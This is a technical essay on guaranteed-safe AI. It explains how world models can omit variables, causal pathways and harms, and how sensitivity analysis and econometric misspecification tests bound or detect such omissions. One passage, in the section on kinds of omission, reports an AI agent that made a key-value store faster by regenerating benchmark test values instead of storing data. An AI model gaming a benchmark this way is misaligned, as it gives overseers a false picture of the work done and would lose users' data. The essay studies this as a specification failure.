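# Detecting omitted variables and unmodelled causal pathways in formal world models

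## World models and what they can leave out

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a developer backs an AI system with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour, rather than relying on test results alone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and gave it three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the states an environment can be in and how they change, including in response to the AI system's outputs. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's variables. The *verifier* is a procedure that certifies that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

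A verifier needs a world model because most harms are indirect effects of an AI system's output. Without one, it could establish that a program never issues a certain command, but not what that command would do to a patient or a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification. They suggest several ways to build one, ranging from learned simulators to abstractions of the laws of physics.

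*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but acknowledges that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the tools this approach needs since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme thesis as of May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI agents take over writing proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

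### What a proof refers to

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses formal methods, warns that such guarantees "are only as good as the model". This warning is old in computer science. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm from October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which the system's designers had not predicted. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the reading, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody launched a counterattack.

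Smith thought that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented this. He pictured the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program corresponds to a model, and program verification grew out of it, but he wrote that there was no theory at all of how the model relates to the world. He accepted that models are partial, since a model that left nothing out would be useless, but actions are not partial in the same way. For example, a computer may calculate a dose from a patient's weight, but the drug it injects also affects parts of the patient that the model leaves out.

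*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) updates the argument for software that AI agents write and distinguishes three gaps. An evaluation gap exists when a checker accepts a program that breaks the stated requirements in some situation the model contains. A requirement gap is a difference between the stated requirements and what people want, and a model gap is a difference between the model and the environment in which the program will run. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. Reasoning inside a model cannot establish that the model omits nothing relevant, because that claim is about what lies outside the model. Enlarging the model raises the same question about the larger one.

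Their argument concerns open and changing environments, and they give a case where it fails. Suppose an 8-bit adder only has to add correctly modulo 256. A model can list all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, which closes both gaps for that property. The gaps reopen as soon as somebody cares about the adder's timing or heat tolerance.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is useful in practice. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, then proves theorems about those rules in Lean, a program for checking proofs. When a prediction fails, its users can trace the failure to a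 particular learned rule and explore further. But explicitness helps less with omissions, which are usually assumptions that nobody wrote down, so a reader of the model has no statement to object to.

### States, graphs and interventions

A *state* gives a value to every variable in a model, and the *state space* is the set of all possible states. In a model of a power line with two variables, load and line temperature, a state is a pair of numbers. The model assigns the same state to two afternoons with the same load and line temperature, even if the weather differed.

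Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state from S and an action from A, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI system observes and the next state. If the set has one member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it has several, which is called *nondeterminism*, the modeller has put no probabilities on the alternatives and the guarantee must hold for each of them. A policy is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. The specification gives each pair of a policy and a world model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. The actual environment is not an input to any of these functions.

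The *ontology* of a model consists of the variables, entities and relations it can describe. Smith's example of a narrow ontology is that of a traffic light triggered by metal detectors under the road. A bicycle contains too little iron to set them off, so in the controller's ontology a waiting cyclist is the same as an empty lane.

A *causal graph* adds arrows, each running from a cause to an effect, with no loops. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the model. To work out its effect, a modeller replaces the variable's equation with that value and recomputes everything downstream, leaving everything upstream unchanged.

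Observing a value and setting it are therefore different operations that can have different consequences. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y takes the value y when somebody sets X to x. The ordinary P(Y = y | X = x) is the frequency of y among cases where X happened to equal x. Lecture slides by Pearl (2022) illustrate the difference with everyday questions. "What if I see…?" is a question about observing, while whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about intervening. Records of past cases are enough to answer the first kind of question but not, alone, the second, because we cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether removing the symptom would cure the disease.

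A safety guarantee requires predicting the effects of interventions, because an AI system's outputs are interventions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, finds that the learned world models now common in robotics and driving are good at predicting likely states but often leave out causal dependencies and operating assumptions. Such a model may capture the association between poor visibility and collisions, but an engineer who has to vouch for the vehicle needs to know how a drop in visibility itself changes the risk.

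### The power-line example

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI controller to set the load on a power line. (Energy dispatch is on Ammann's list of applications, although the programme's initial focus is cybersecurity.) The line must not overheat, so the specification limits its temperature. The company builds its world model from years of records that contain only load and line temperature.

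On hot days people run their air conditioners, which raises the load on the power line. The hot air also warms the line directly. Neither the records nor the model includes air temperature. High loads coincide with hot lines in the data, and in the fitted model the load accounts for all of that association.

While customers' demand sets the load, a high load is a sign of a hot day, so the model's temperature forecasts are right on average. When the line approaches its ceiling on a hot afternoon and the controller cuts the load, the model predicts that the cut will remove the heat that came from the current and also some heat that really came from the air. But the air is as hot as before, so the line cools by less than predicted. It may therefore exceed its ceiling even if the verifier proved that it wouldn't and every step of the proof is correct.

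### Four kinds of omission

Air heat in this example is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded common cause of two modelled variables. It affected the old data and distorted what the company learned from them.

A model can also contain all the right variables but lack a pathway between two of them. Smith mentions a program for drug therapy that might compute a patient's absorption rate from weight alone, or from weight, age and sex. Suppose the drug also irritates the gut, so that each dose slows the absorption of the next. The model includes both dose and absorption, but has no arrow from dose to absorption. A proof that the drug never builds up to a toxic level would then rest on the unstated assumption that dose does not affect absorption.

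A world model can also omit mechanisms that don't operate until conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its evaluators infer a failure rate below one in a million miles. If human drivers later get used to such vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them, that inference no longer holds. No analysis of the million miles could have found this reaction, because it did not exist while the vehicles were new. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such shifts will occur, because the use of powerful AI itself creates unprecedented situations.

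The remaining kind is a harm for which the specification has no variable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on enforceable limits for AI agents, gives the example of a payment that stays within its recorded budget while the service charges additional fees. The power line's specification covers only temperature, so a controller that cools the line by cutting power to a hospital satisfies it. The harm would go unnoticed even if the model predicted load and temperature perfectly.

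This last kind of omission differs from a missing variable because correcting the model of the environment may not correct the specification. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under labels and returns them on request. The agent made it about six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's predictable test values on the fly instead of storing them. More realistic test data would have narrowed the model gap, but the specification would still have lacked the requirement that the store keep whatever its customers put into it.

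### Wrong numbers and unknown unknowns

An omission differs from a wrong parameter value, though the two can look alike to an observer. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway through an intersection when the cross-light turned green. The controller's model included a crossing time, but it was too short for a tractor. A longer crossing time would fix that but make everyone else wait longer. It would not help a cyclist whom the detector fails to register, because the model omits that cyclist.

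If a model has the right form but a wrong number, fitting it to more records will usually bring the number closer to its true value. In the power line model, the fitted effect of load is also wrong, but the cause is that air temperature is missing. An engineer who refits the model to ten more years of the same two columns will get the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. The distinction between a wrong number and an omission is least clear for missing pathways, because leaving out an arrow amounts to fixing its strength at zero. If the modeller had kept the arrow and left its strength open, they might have corrected the error by fitting the model to data.

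It also matters whether people know about an omission. Smith remarks that traffic modellers typically leave out the temperaments of taxi drivers, though they know about them. An engineer can measure a variable that is known but neglected, or ask how strong its effect would have to be for the guarantee to fail. Air heat is probably such a variable, since anyone who works with power lines could name it. An *unknown unknown* is a relevant possibility that nobody building or checking the model has thought of, and nobody can bound the effect of a particular variable before someone has thought of it.

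Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on who is involved. The moon was well known in 1960, and somebody outside the project could probably have raised it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to require that a store keep its customers' values. This is a reason to bring in a *critic* (a person, test or AI system that looks for faults in a world model), but not to expect much from simply adding reviewers. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same requirements and the same model check a program against the same premises, so more reviews of that sort add scrutiny but no evidence about the world.

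A critic with plenty of data but no causal knowledge cannot compute the answer either. Pearl holds that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding bias, and that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. For each kind of omission, we should therefore ask which critic could find it, and with what data or knowledge. An experimenter free to vary the load at random might discover that something was wrong with the power-line model without ever thinking of the weather, but could learn nothing about aggressive drivers until drivers had begun to change. No measurement of load and temperature would reveal the hospital, so somebody would have to point out that it needs electricity.

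## The error from an omitted variable and how to bound it

The power company's model attributes heat from the air to the load. If someone identifies and measures the missing variable, a short calculation gives the size of this error. Otherwise, the company's two columns of data may show no sign of the omission. An engineer can still bound the error by assuming a maximum strength for whatever is missing, but that maximum has to come from information outside the two columns.

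### Omitted-variable bias

In the example, line temperature is Y = X + Z + noise, where X is the load and Z is the air temperature. Each quantity is measured as a deviation from its average. X, Z and the noise each have variance 1, X and Z have a correlation of 0.6, and the noise is unrelated to both. If the load rises by one unit while the air temperature stays the same, the line warms by one unit, so the true effect of load is 1.0.

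The company has no column for Z. It fits a straight line to X and Y by least squares, which means choosing the slope that makes the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. (A residual is the difference between an observed value and the model's prediction.) To find the slope it will get, split Z into the part that a straight line through X can predict and a remainder W that is uncorrelated with X. The slope of Z on X is their covariance divided by the variance of X, here 0.6, so Z = 0.6X + W. Substituting this into the equation for temperature gives

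Y = X + (0.6X + W) + noise = 1.6X + (W + noise).

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with X, so least squares returns a slope of 1.6. The general rule is

fitted slope = true slope + (effect of the omitted variable on Y) × (slope of the omitted variable on X).

The second term is the *omitted-variable bias*. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, suggest remembering it as "impact times its imbalance". The impact is how much the outcome differs when the omitted variable differs by one unit, and the imbalance is how much the omitted variable differs between cases that are one unit apart in X. Here the bias is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

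Suppose the load is 2 units above average on a hot afternoon. On such afternoons the air is typically 1.2 units above average and the line is 3.2 above. If the ceiling is 2, the controller might cut the load by one unit, because the model predicts that this will cool the line by 1.6 units, to a safe 1.6. The line actually cools by only 1.0, to about 2.2, which is above the ceiling, because the air still contributes its 1.2 units.

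The bias disappears if either factor is zero. Wind that is uncorrelated with load cools the line and makes the data noisier, but the fitted slope is still right on average. If people heat their homes with electricity and use more of it on windy days, wind both raises the load and cools the line. The product of the two factors is then negative, and the fitted slope is too small. A controller that raises the load on a calm day will overheat a line that the model predicted would be safe.

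The rule is algebraic and holds whichever way the causal arrows run, so it cannot establish whether leaving a variable out was a mistake. If the load itself warmed the air around the line, that warming would be part of the load's effect, and a company that adjusted for it would underestimate what cutting the load achieves. Cinelli and Hazlett caution that adding covariates indiscriminately can create or amplify bias. The engineer needs a causal graph to decide which omissions matter.

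### Why load and temperature alone cannot reveal it

Least squares guarantees that the residuals are uncorrelated with the load, X, whether the model is correct or badly wrong, because if any correlation remained, a different slope would fit better. The natural check of plotting the residuals against the load will therefore show no linear trend in either case.

Two uncorrelated quantities may still be related. For instance, the residuals might scatter more widely at high loads. But if jointly Gaussian variables, whose distribution is a bell curve in every direction, are uncorrelated, they are also independent. When load, air heat and noise are jointly Gaussian, the residuals therefore contain no information about the load, just as they would if the company's model were true.

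If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with known averages, their variances and covariance determine their joint distribution. In the example, X has variance 1, Y has variance 4.2, and their covariance is 1.6. Any model that reproduces these three numbers fits the company's records as well as any other, and the following three models all reproduce them.

| Model of line temperature | Correlation of air heat with load | Noise variance | Fall when a controller cuts load by one unit |
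|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X + Z + noise (the truth) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Y = 1.6X + noise (the company's model) | no air heat in the model | 1.64 | 1.6 |
| Y = 2Z + noise (load has no effect) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The three causal models are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same distribution of recorded data. A test that uses only X and Y therefore behaves the same way under all three and cannot reveal Z. Econometric tests for misspecification need additional information or structure that this example lacks, such as a curved relationship or another recorded variable.

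More records would make the wrong slope more precise without correcting it. The slope would lie about 125 standard errors from zero with 10,000 records and about 1,250 with a million. A tiny p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) therefore doesn't rule out a missing variable.

Forecasting accuracy does not expose the error either. While customers set the load, forecasts with the slope of 1.6 have an error variance of 1.64, the lowest possible from load alone, compared with 2 for forecasts with the true slope of 1.0. An engineer who compared the two on new records would reject the causally correct model, because the slope of 1.6 also reflects the load's value as a sign of hot weather.

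Once a controller sets the load without regard to the weather, the load no longer indicates what the weather is. If the load still varies as much as before, the error variance of the company's model rises to 2.36, while that of a model with the true slope stays at 2. The ranking of the two models reverses only when somebody intervenes, so randomising the load would be informative, whereas a long record of good forecasts is not.

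### Cornfield's inequality

*Sensitivity analysis* uses the data to calculate how strong a missing variable would have to be to account for a given association, although the data cannot rule such a variable out. The idea goes back to a dispute about smoking. A study by Hammond and Horn had found that smokers were 10.73 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 without knowing what the gene might be.

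Suppose that Fisher was right and smoking is harmless. Let the gene multiply the risk of cancer by g, and let a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry it. The *relative risk*, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

RR = (1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀).

This fraction cannot exceed either p₁/p₀ or g. To produce a relative risk of 10.73, the gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73. Cornfield and colleagues proved the first bound, and Schlesselman later added the second.

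The original argument assumed a hidden variable with only two values and could only address whether the whole effect was spurious. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed both restrictions. Let a be the largest ratio by which any level of the hidden variable is more common among the exposed than the unexposed. Let b be the ratio between the highest and lowest risks that the hidden variable can produce at a fixed exposure. Then

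true RR ≥ observed RR ÷ [ab / (a + b − 1)].

The hidden variable can have any number of levels or be a collection of variables. The new bound is also stricter than Cornfield's. Two ratios of 10.73 give a divisor of 5.63, so a gene that just met both of Cornfield's conditions would still leave smokers with at least 1.91 times nonsmokers' risk. If the two ratios are equal, both must reach 20.95 to explain the association away.

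### The E-value

That last number is what VanderWeele and Ding later called the *E-value*. To derive it, set a = b and ask what common value would reduce the true relative risk to 1, meaning no effect. The equation a²/(2a − 1) = RR has the solution

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

Suppose the power line exceeds its ceiling twice as often on days of high load as on days of low load. This risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A missing variable could account for the entire doubling if it were 3.41 times as common on high-load days and multiplied the risk of overheating by 3.41. One ratio can be lower if the other is higher, so ratios of 3 and 4 would also suffice.

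The E-value is used to assess whether an apparent effect may not exist. A safety analyst often has the opposite worry, that an effect exists but the data don't show it. The E-value doesn't help with this, because it is 1 whenever the observed relative risk is 1. The analyst can instead use the same bound in reverse, multiplying the observed relative risk by ab/(a + b − 1) rather than dividing by it. If a and b could both be as high as 2, an observed relative risk of 1 might hide a true relative risk of 1.33. An engineer who leaves an arrow out of a causal graph because the data show no association is assuming that no omitted variable is masking an effect.

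### The robustness value

World models more often contain slopes than relative risks. For these, Cinelli and Hazlett rewrote omitted-variable bias in terms of two percentages. Let p be the share of the variance of X that the missing variable explains, and r the share it explains of the variance in Y that remains after accounting for X. Let s be the standard deviation of the residuals of Y divided by the standard deviation of X. Then

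size of the bias = √(r × p / (1 − p)) × s.

If the model contains other recorded variables, all of these quantities refer to what remains after adjusting for them.

In the power-line example, air heat explains 36% of the variance of the load, which is the square of their 0.6 correlation. The company's residuals have a variance of 1.64, of which 0.64 comes from the air, so r is 39%. The ratio s is √1.64, or 1.28. The formula gives √(0.39 × 0.36/0.64) × 1.28 = 0.6, which matches the direct calculation.

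The *robustness value* condenses this into one number. It is the percentage that a missing variable would have to explain of both X and the remaining variance of Y to produce an error of a given size. If k is that error divided by s, setting p = r and solving gives

robustness value = ½(√(k⁴ + 4k²) − k²).

To reduce the fitted slope of 1.6 to zero, a missing variable would have to explain 69% of each. Reducing it to 1.0 would take only 37%. The actual figures for air heat are 36% and 39%, on either side of that threshold. The company's controller fails well before the effect of load reaches zero, so the 69% could falsely reassure the company. For a safety case, the relevant robustness value is therefore the one for the smallest error that would break the guarantee.

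A limit on p is enough to bound the error, even if an engineer knows nothing about r and sets it to 1. A missing variable can explain at most all of the remaining variance in Y, so r cannot exceed 1. But p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, because a load that follows the weather almost perfectly hardly ever varies by itself, which leaves little evidence in the records about what load alone does. In the example, a missing variable that explained all of the remaining variation in temperature would need to explain only 18% of the variation in load to cause the error of 0.6.

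### A bound without a name

These formulas depend only on how strong the missing variable is, not on what it is or its units. If several variables are missing, we can add them up, each weighted by its effect on temperature, and treat the sum as a single missing variable. Cinelli and Hazlett show that leaving out this sum causes the same error as leaving out the whole group, and that the sum explains no more of X than the group does. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the error from the group. The group can include squares and products, so the limit also covers curved relationships.

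So an engineer can bound the joint effect of variables that nobody has thought of. If everything missing from the power-line model explains at most 40% of the variance in load and 40% of the remaining variance in temperature, the bias is at most 0.66, and the true effect of load lies between 0.94 and 2.26. A verifier could then require the controller to be safe for every value in that range, which means using a set of world models instead of one.

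The range covers only the effect of load on temperature under conditions like those in the records, not mechanisms that start operating later or harms for which the specification has no variable.

### Where the maximum comes from

The weak point is the assumed 40%. Had the engineer assumed 20% for each share, the range would have been 1.31 to 1.89, which excludes the true effect of 1.0, even though every step of the calculation would still have been correct. Ding and VanderWeele explain, in discussing their title, that saying confounding must satisfy a certain inequality to explain an association requires no assumption about the confounder, but saying the confounding stays below some level does.

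*The impossible confounder* examines whether hidden differences between people could account for the apparent effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines, and its result depends as much on the assumed range of confounder strengths as on the vaccine data. Vaccinated people had 0.08 times the risk of disease that unvaccinated people had. The researchers drew possible confounders from a range of strengths and calculated what share would be strong enough to explain this difference. That share rose to 3.9% when they widened the range to allow a confounder up to 20 times as common among the vaccinated, with a protective effect as extreme as a 1,000-fold reduction in risk. They find such strengths biologically implausible, which seems reasonable.

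Researchers often try to avoid guessing how strong a missing variable is by comparing it with recorded ones. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of people from Darfur, in which those injured in attacks on their villages were somewhat more favourable towards peace. The difference was 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a robustness value of 13.9%. Attackers targeted women for sexual violence but otherwise had little information about individuals, so gender was arguably the strongest influence on who within a village was harmed. A hidden variable as strong as gender would leave 77% of the estimate, and one three times as strong would leave 32%. The argument is persuasive because we know how the attacks happened.

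The comparison can also mislead because many researchers estimate a recorded variable's strength from the same regression that omits the hidden one, and the omission distorts that estimate too. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a case in which a treatment has no effect and the recorded and hidden variables are equally strong. The regression gave an effect of 0.5. The informal comparison suggested that a hidden variable as strong as the recorded one would still leave an effect of 0.31, when in fact it would leave none. Cinelli and Hazlett derive a corrected comparison that gives the right answer. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports a related failure in earlier methods, which can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the recorded variables are correlated with the missing ones.

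Even when the comparison is correct, researchers need a reason to believe that the missing variable is no stronger than the recorded one. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) links the changes researchers see when they drop recorded variables to sensitivity parameters, but notes that bias from recorded variables need not be informative about bias from unrecorded ones. The power company has recorded only load and temperature, so it has no variable to compare with the missing one. If it added a column for public holidays, it could claim that no missing variable is stronger than holidays and get a very narrow range. Cinelli and Hazlett warn about this, since weak covariates make bounds look better. They also refuse to name a safe robustness value. In their view, 15% could be good news if researchers know how the treatment was assigned, but would mean little otherwise.

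### The dispute over E-values

Epidemiologists have argued about these issues mostly in connection with the E-value, which is easy to compute. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, repeated their proposal that researchers report it whenever they are interested in a causal effect. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Researchers concluded in only 14 of these papers that confounding probably threatened some of their main conclusions. The median E-value was 1.82 where they thought confounding unlikely to affect a result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the E-value seems to have had little influence on their judgement.

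The E-value depends only on the observed relative risk, so it does not measure how complete a model is. Two studies with the same relative risk get the same E-value, even if one adjusted for everything known to matter and the other adjusted for nothing. Some readers have taken the E-value for a measure of completeness, which is a serious mistake for anybody who wants to know what a world model omits. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis, cannabidiol and cannabinoid genotoxicity*, for example, describes E-values as estimating how far a model is "formally complete".

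The critics disagreed about whether the E-value makes people too confident in an association or too doubtful of it. Ioannidis and colleagues feared that it would give false comfort, because dozens of modest confounders might together be very strong. MacLehose and colleagues saw "unwarranted paranoia" in calculating E-values for confounders that nobody suspects. Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*, likewise asked how often an unsuspected confounder had overturned an association that people took seriously.

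Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argued that both complaints are right. They used Swedish records of 288,253 cancer patients to study whether anti-inflammatory drugs were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated the 14 possible confounders in the records as the complete list, then left some out so that they could compare the bounds with a known answer. With all 14 left out, the relative risk was 1.24 instead of 1.15, a modest error. The E-value was 1.79, but the actual strengths of the omitted confounders, by Ding and VanderWeele's definitions, were 9.93 and 261. Even with these strengths known, the bound would imply only that the true relative risk was at least 0.13.

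The strengths are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of all the hidden variables, even if few patients have them. A rare combination can produce a very large ratio while hardly affecting the average. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced the error to below 1%, but the guaranteed lower bound did not exceed 1 until the analysis included 11 of the 14. Analysts who find 1.79 reassuring underestimate how strong confounders can be by this measure. If they knew how strong confounders can be, they would overestimate the error instead.

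The E-value's defenders accept much of this criticism. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, offer no cut-offs and want researchers to name likely confounders and compare the E-value with the strength of measured ones. They think the method works best when there is a single known unmeasured confounder, or when the study has adjusted for all known confounders and an unknown one might remain. If several important confounders are unmeasured, they would rather find other data. They defend routine reporting by pointing to 69 comparison papers without E-values, 52 of which apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Sjölander and Greenland accept the E-value as a quick check on one known confounder, but doubt that studies often meet the defenders' conditions.

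I think the critics are right about E-values as a routine summary, but their objection is weaker against the underlying bound. Cornfield had no list of confounders either, and his argument worked because only an extraordinary gene could have explained a relative risk of 10.73. A typical E-value of around 1.8 means that an unremarkable confounder could explain the result. Pessimism is more useful to a safety engineer than to an epidemiologist, because a limit on line temperature has to hold even on the rare day when all the adverse conditions coincide. For the same reason, it would be unsafe for the engineer to adopt a low maximum from common practice.

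### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Chernozhukov and colleagues generalised the bias formula from linear regressions to regressions of any shape. The bias is then the covariance of two errors that the omission causes, one in the predicted outcome and one in the weights that turn predictions into an estimate of the effect. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of the same product form, valid for every distribution, on the correlation that remains between two variables after adjustment. It should therefore be possible to bound the error in a world model with curved or interacting effects.

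*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the formula and the robustness value to treatments assigned to whole groups, such as when a controller sets one load target for an entire district. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) extends the robustness value to two strategies for dealing with a hidden confounder. One uses an instrument, a variable that shifts X and affects Y only through X, and the other uses recorded stand-ins for the confounder. Both strategies rely on assumptions that may fail, and a common scale lets an engineer compare how large a failure each can tolerate.

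All of these methods require the analyst to supply the omitted variable's maximum strength. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, describes sensitivity analysis as something of a conundrum because decision makers value information about robustness, but using it usually requires direct judgements about how large a bias is plausible. There are also many ways to define how strong a missing variable is relative to the recorded ones, and each leads to a different check. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) proposes formal criteria for choosing among them. It also points out that data alone cannot refute the assumption that the bias is zero, so they cannot refute the weaker assumption that the bias is within some limit.

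## Misspecification tests from econometrics

Econometricians have many tests for whether a fitted model is wrong. None can find the missing air heat from load and temperature alone, because observationally equivalent models fit those two columns equally well. But the tests are sensitive to different faults, and some can reveal the omission if the company records one more suitable variable.

The *null hypothesis* of each test is that the model is right in some respect. The analyst computes a statistic whose distribution is known if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the model if the result would be improbable under that distribution. The *level* of the test is how often it rejects a model that is right, usually 5%. Its *power* against a fault is how often it rejects when that fault is present. If a test with a 5% level also has 5% power against a fault, it is useless for finding that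 fault, because it rejects just as often when nothing is wrong.

### RESET and Bierens's test

James Ramsey published RESET, the Regression Equation Specification Error Test, in 1969. An analyst fits a regression, adds the squares and cubes of its fitted values as explanatory variables, and fits it again. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients on the added terms are all zero. The F-statistic measures how much these terms reduce the sum of squared residuals, compared with what chance alone would produce.

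Slides titled *Regression Specification Error Test (RESET test)* (2014) give an example from Jeffrey Wooldridge's econometrics textbook. A regression of house prices on lot size, floor area and number of bedrooms fails the test, with an F-statistic of 4.67 and a p-value of 0.012. Taking logarithms of the price and the two areas lowers the statistic to 2.57 and raises the p-value to 0.083, so the model passes at the 5% level. The second model passes because its functional form is better, although both models omit the neighbourhood and the age of the house.

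Wooldridge (2011), in *Interpretation RESET-Test*, a message to a statistical software mailing list, explains why this happens. If y is linear in x and z, and the mean of z given x is linear in x, then the mean of y given x is also linear in x. Omitting z generally makes the slope a wrong estimate of the effect of x, but it leaves no curvature for the added powers to explain. In large samples, RESET then rejects no more often than its significance level.

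The power line meets these conditions exactly, since at load x the air heat averages 0.6x and the line temperature 1.6x. The squares of the fitted values are 2.56x², and their true coefficient is zero. RESET will therefore reject the company's model in 5% of samples, whether the company has a hundred records or a million. *RESET* (2022) reports a simulation with 1,000 observations of wages and education in which the test also missed a relevant variable that had been deliberately left out of the model, with a p-value of 0.94.

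Wooldridge also describes a case in which adding a relevant variable makes a model fail RESET. In the example, y depends on x, z and the square of z, and z is independent of x. A regression on x and z fails because it omits the square, but a regression on x alone passes because the average of y given x is a straight line. An analyst who used RESET to choose between these models would drop z, even though it affects y.

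RESET adds only a few powers, so it can miss some curves. In 1982 Herman Bierens published a test that, with enough data, detects any error in the *conditional mean*, the average outcome at each combination of values of the recorded variables. The null hypothesis is that the residuals average zero at every such combination. The analyst rescales X to a bounded range, multiplies each residual by a weight such as exp(tX), and averages the products. This average is close to zero for every t if the null hypothesis is true, but differs from zero for almost every t if the conditional mean is wrong. The test statistic adds up the squared averages over a range of t.

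Bierens's test does not detect the air heat either. The company's residual is W + noise, where W is the part of the air heat that load does not predict. Load and air heat are jointly Gaussian, so W averages zero at every load, and so does the noise. The test is correct not to reject, because 1.6X is the average temperature at load X, even though it does not predict the effect of cutting load.

Recording more variables leaves fewer to omit but makes the conditional mean harder to test. *Model checking for generalized linear models* (2014) discusses a test by Zheng, which checks whether cases with similar recorded values have similar residuals. With n cases, p recorded variables and neighbourhoods of width h, the smallest error that such a test can reliably detect is proportional to n^(−1/2) × h^(−p/4). At a width of 0.1, going from one variable to five makes this error ten times as large.

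### White's information matrix test

An omitted variable may also affect how widely the outcomes scatter, which Halbert White's 1982 information matrix test can detect. The test applies to models that specify a full probability distribution. In such models, there are two ways to estimate how much information the data contain about the parameters. One uses the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data. The other uses how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from case to case. Under the null hypothesis that the model is correct, the two estimates agree in large samples. The test statistic measures the gap between them.

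In a regression with Gaussian noise, the slope part of this gap is proportional to the average of X²(e² − s²), where e is a residual and s² is the average squared residual. This average is close to zero if the residuals have the same spread at every load. Other parts of the statistic measure whether the residuals are skewed or have heavy tails. The company's residuals are Gaussian with a variance of 1.64 at every load, so the test has no power to detect the missing air heat.

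Suppose instead that the company omits wind, which varies independently of load but changes how strongly load heats the line. Let Y = X + 0.5VX + noise, where the wind V has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The fitted slope of 1.0 is right on average, but the residual variance is 1 + 0.25X², which is twice as large at a load of 2 as at an average load. With enough records, White's test rejects this model even though its slope is correct, whereas it misses the earlier omission that makes the slope wrong. The rejection is still useful for safety, because a model that assumes constant residual variance would underestimate how often the line overheats at high loads.

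### Hausman's test

The company needs another column of data to find the confounder. Jerry Hausman's 1978 test compares two estimates of the same effect that agree in large samples if the model is right but generally differ if it is wrong. A common pair is the least-squares slope and an estimate from an instrument, a variable that must be connected with line temperature only through the load. Suppose a factory supplied by the line closes for maintenance on dates unrelated to the weather. The instrumental estimate is the schedule's covariance with line temperature divided by its covariance with load, which equals 1.0, the true effect.

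The null hypothesis is that load is uncorrelated with everything missing from the model. If so, both estimates are right in large samples but least squares is more precise, and the statistic is

H = (instrumental estimate − least-squares estimate)² / (variance of the instrumental estimate − variance of the least-squares estimate).

If the factory's schedule has a correlation of 0.5 with load and the company has 1,000 records, H is about 0.36/0.0064, or 56, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The company would learn that something is wrong with its slope even if nobody had thought of the weather. *Tests for Endogeneity and Instrument Suitability* (Dhrymes, 2003) proposes two alternatives to Hausman's test that are simpler to carry out and perform at least as well.

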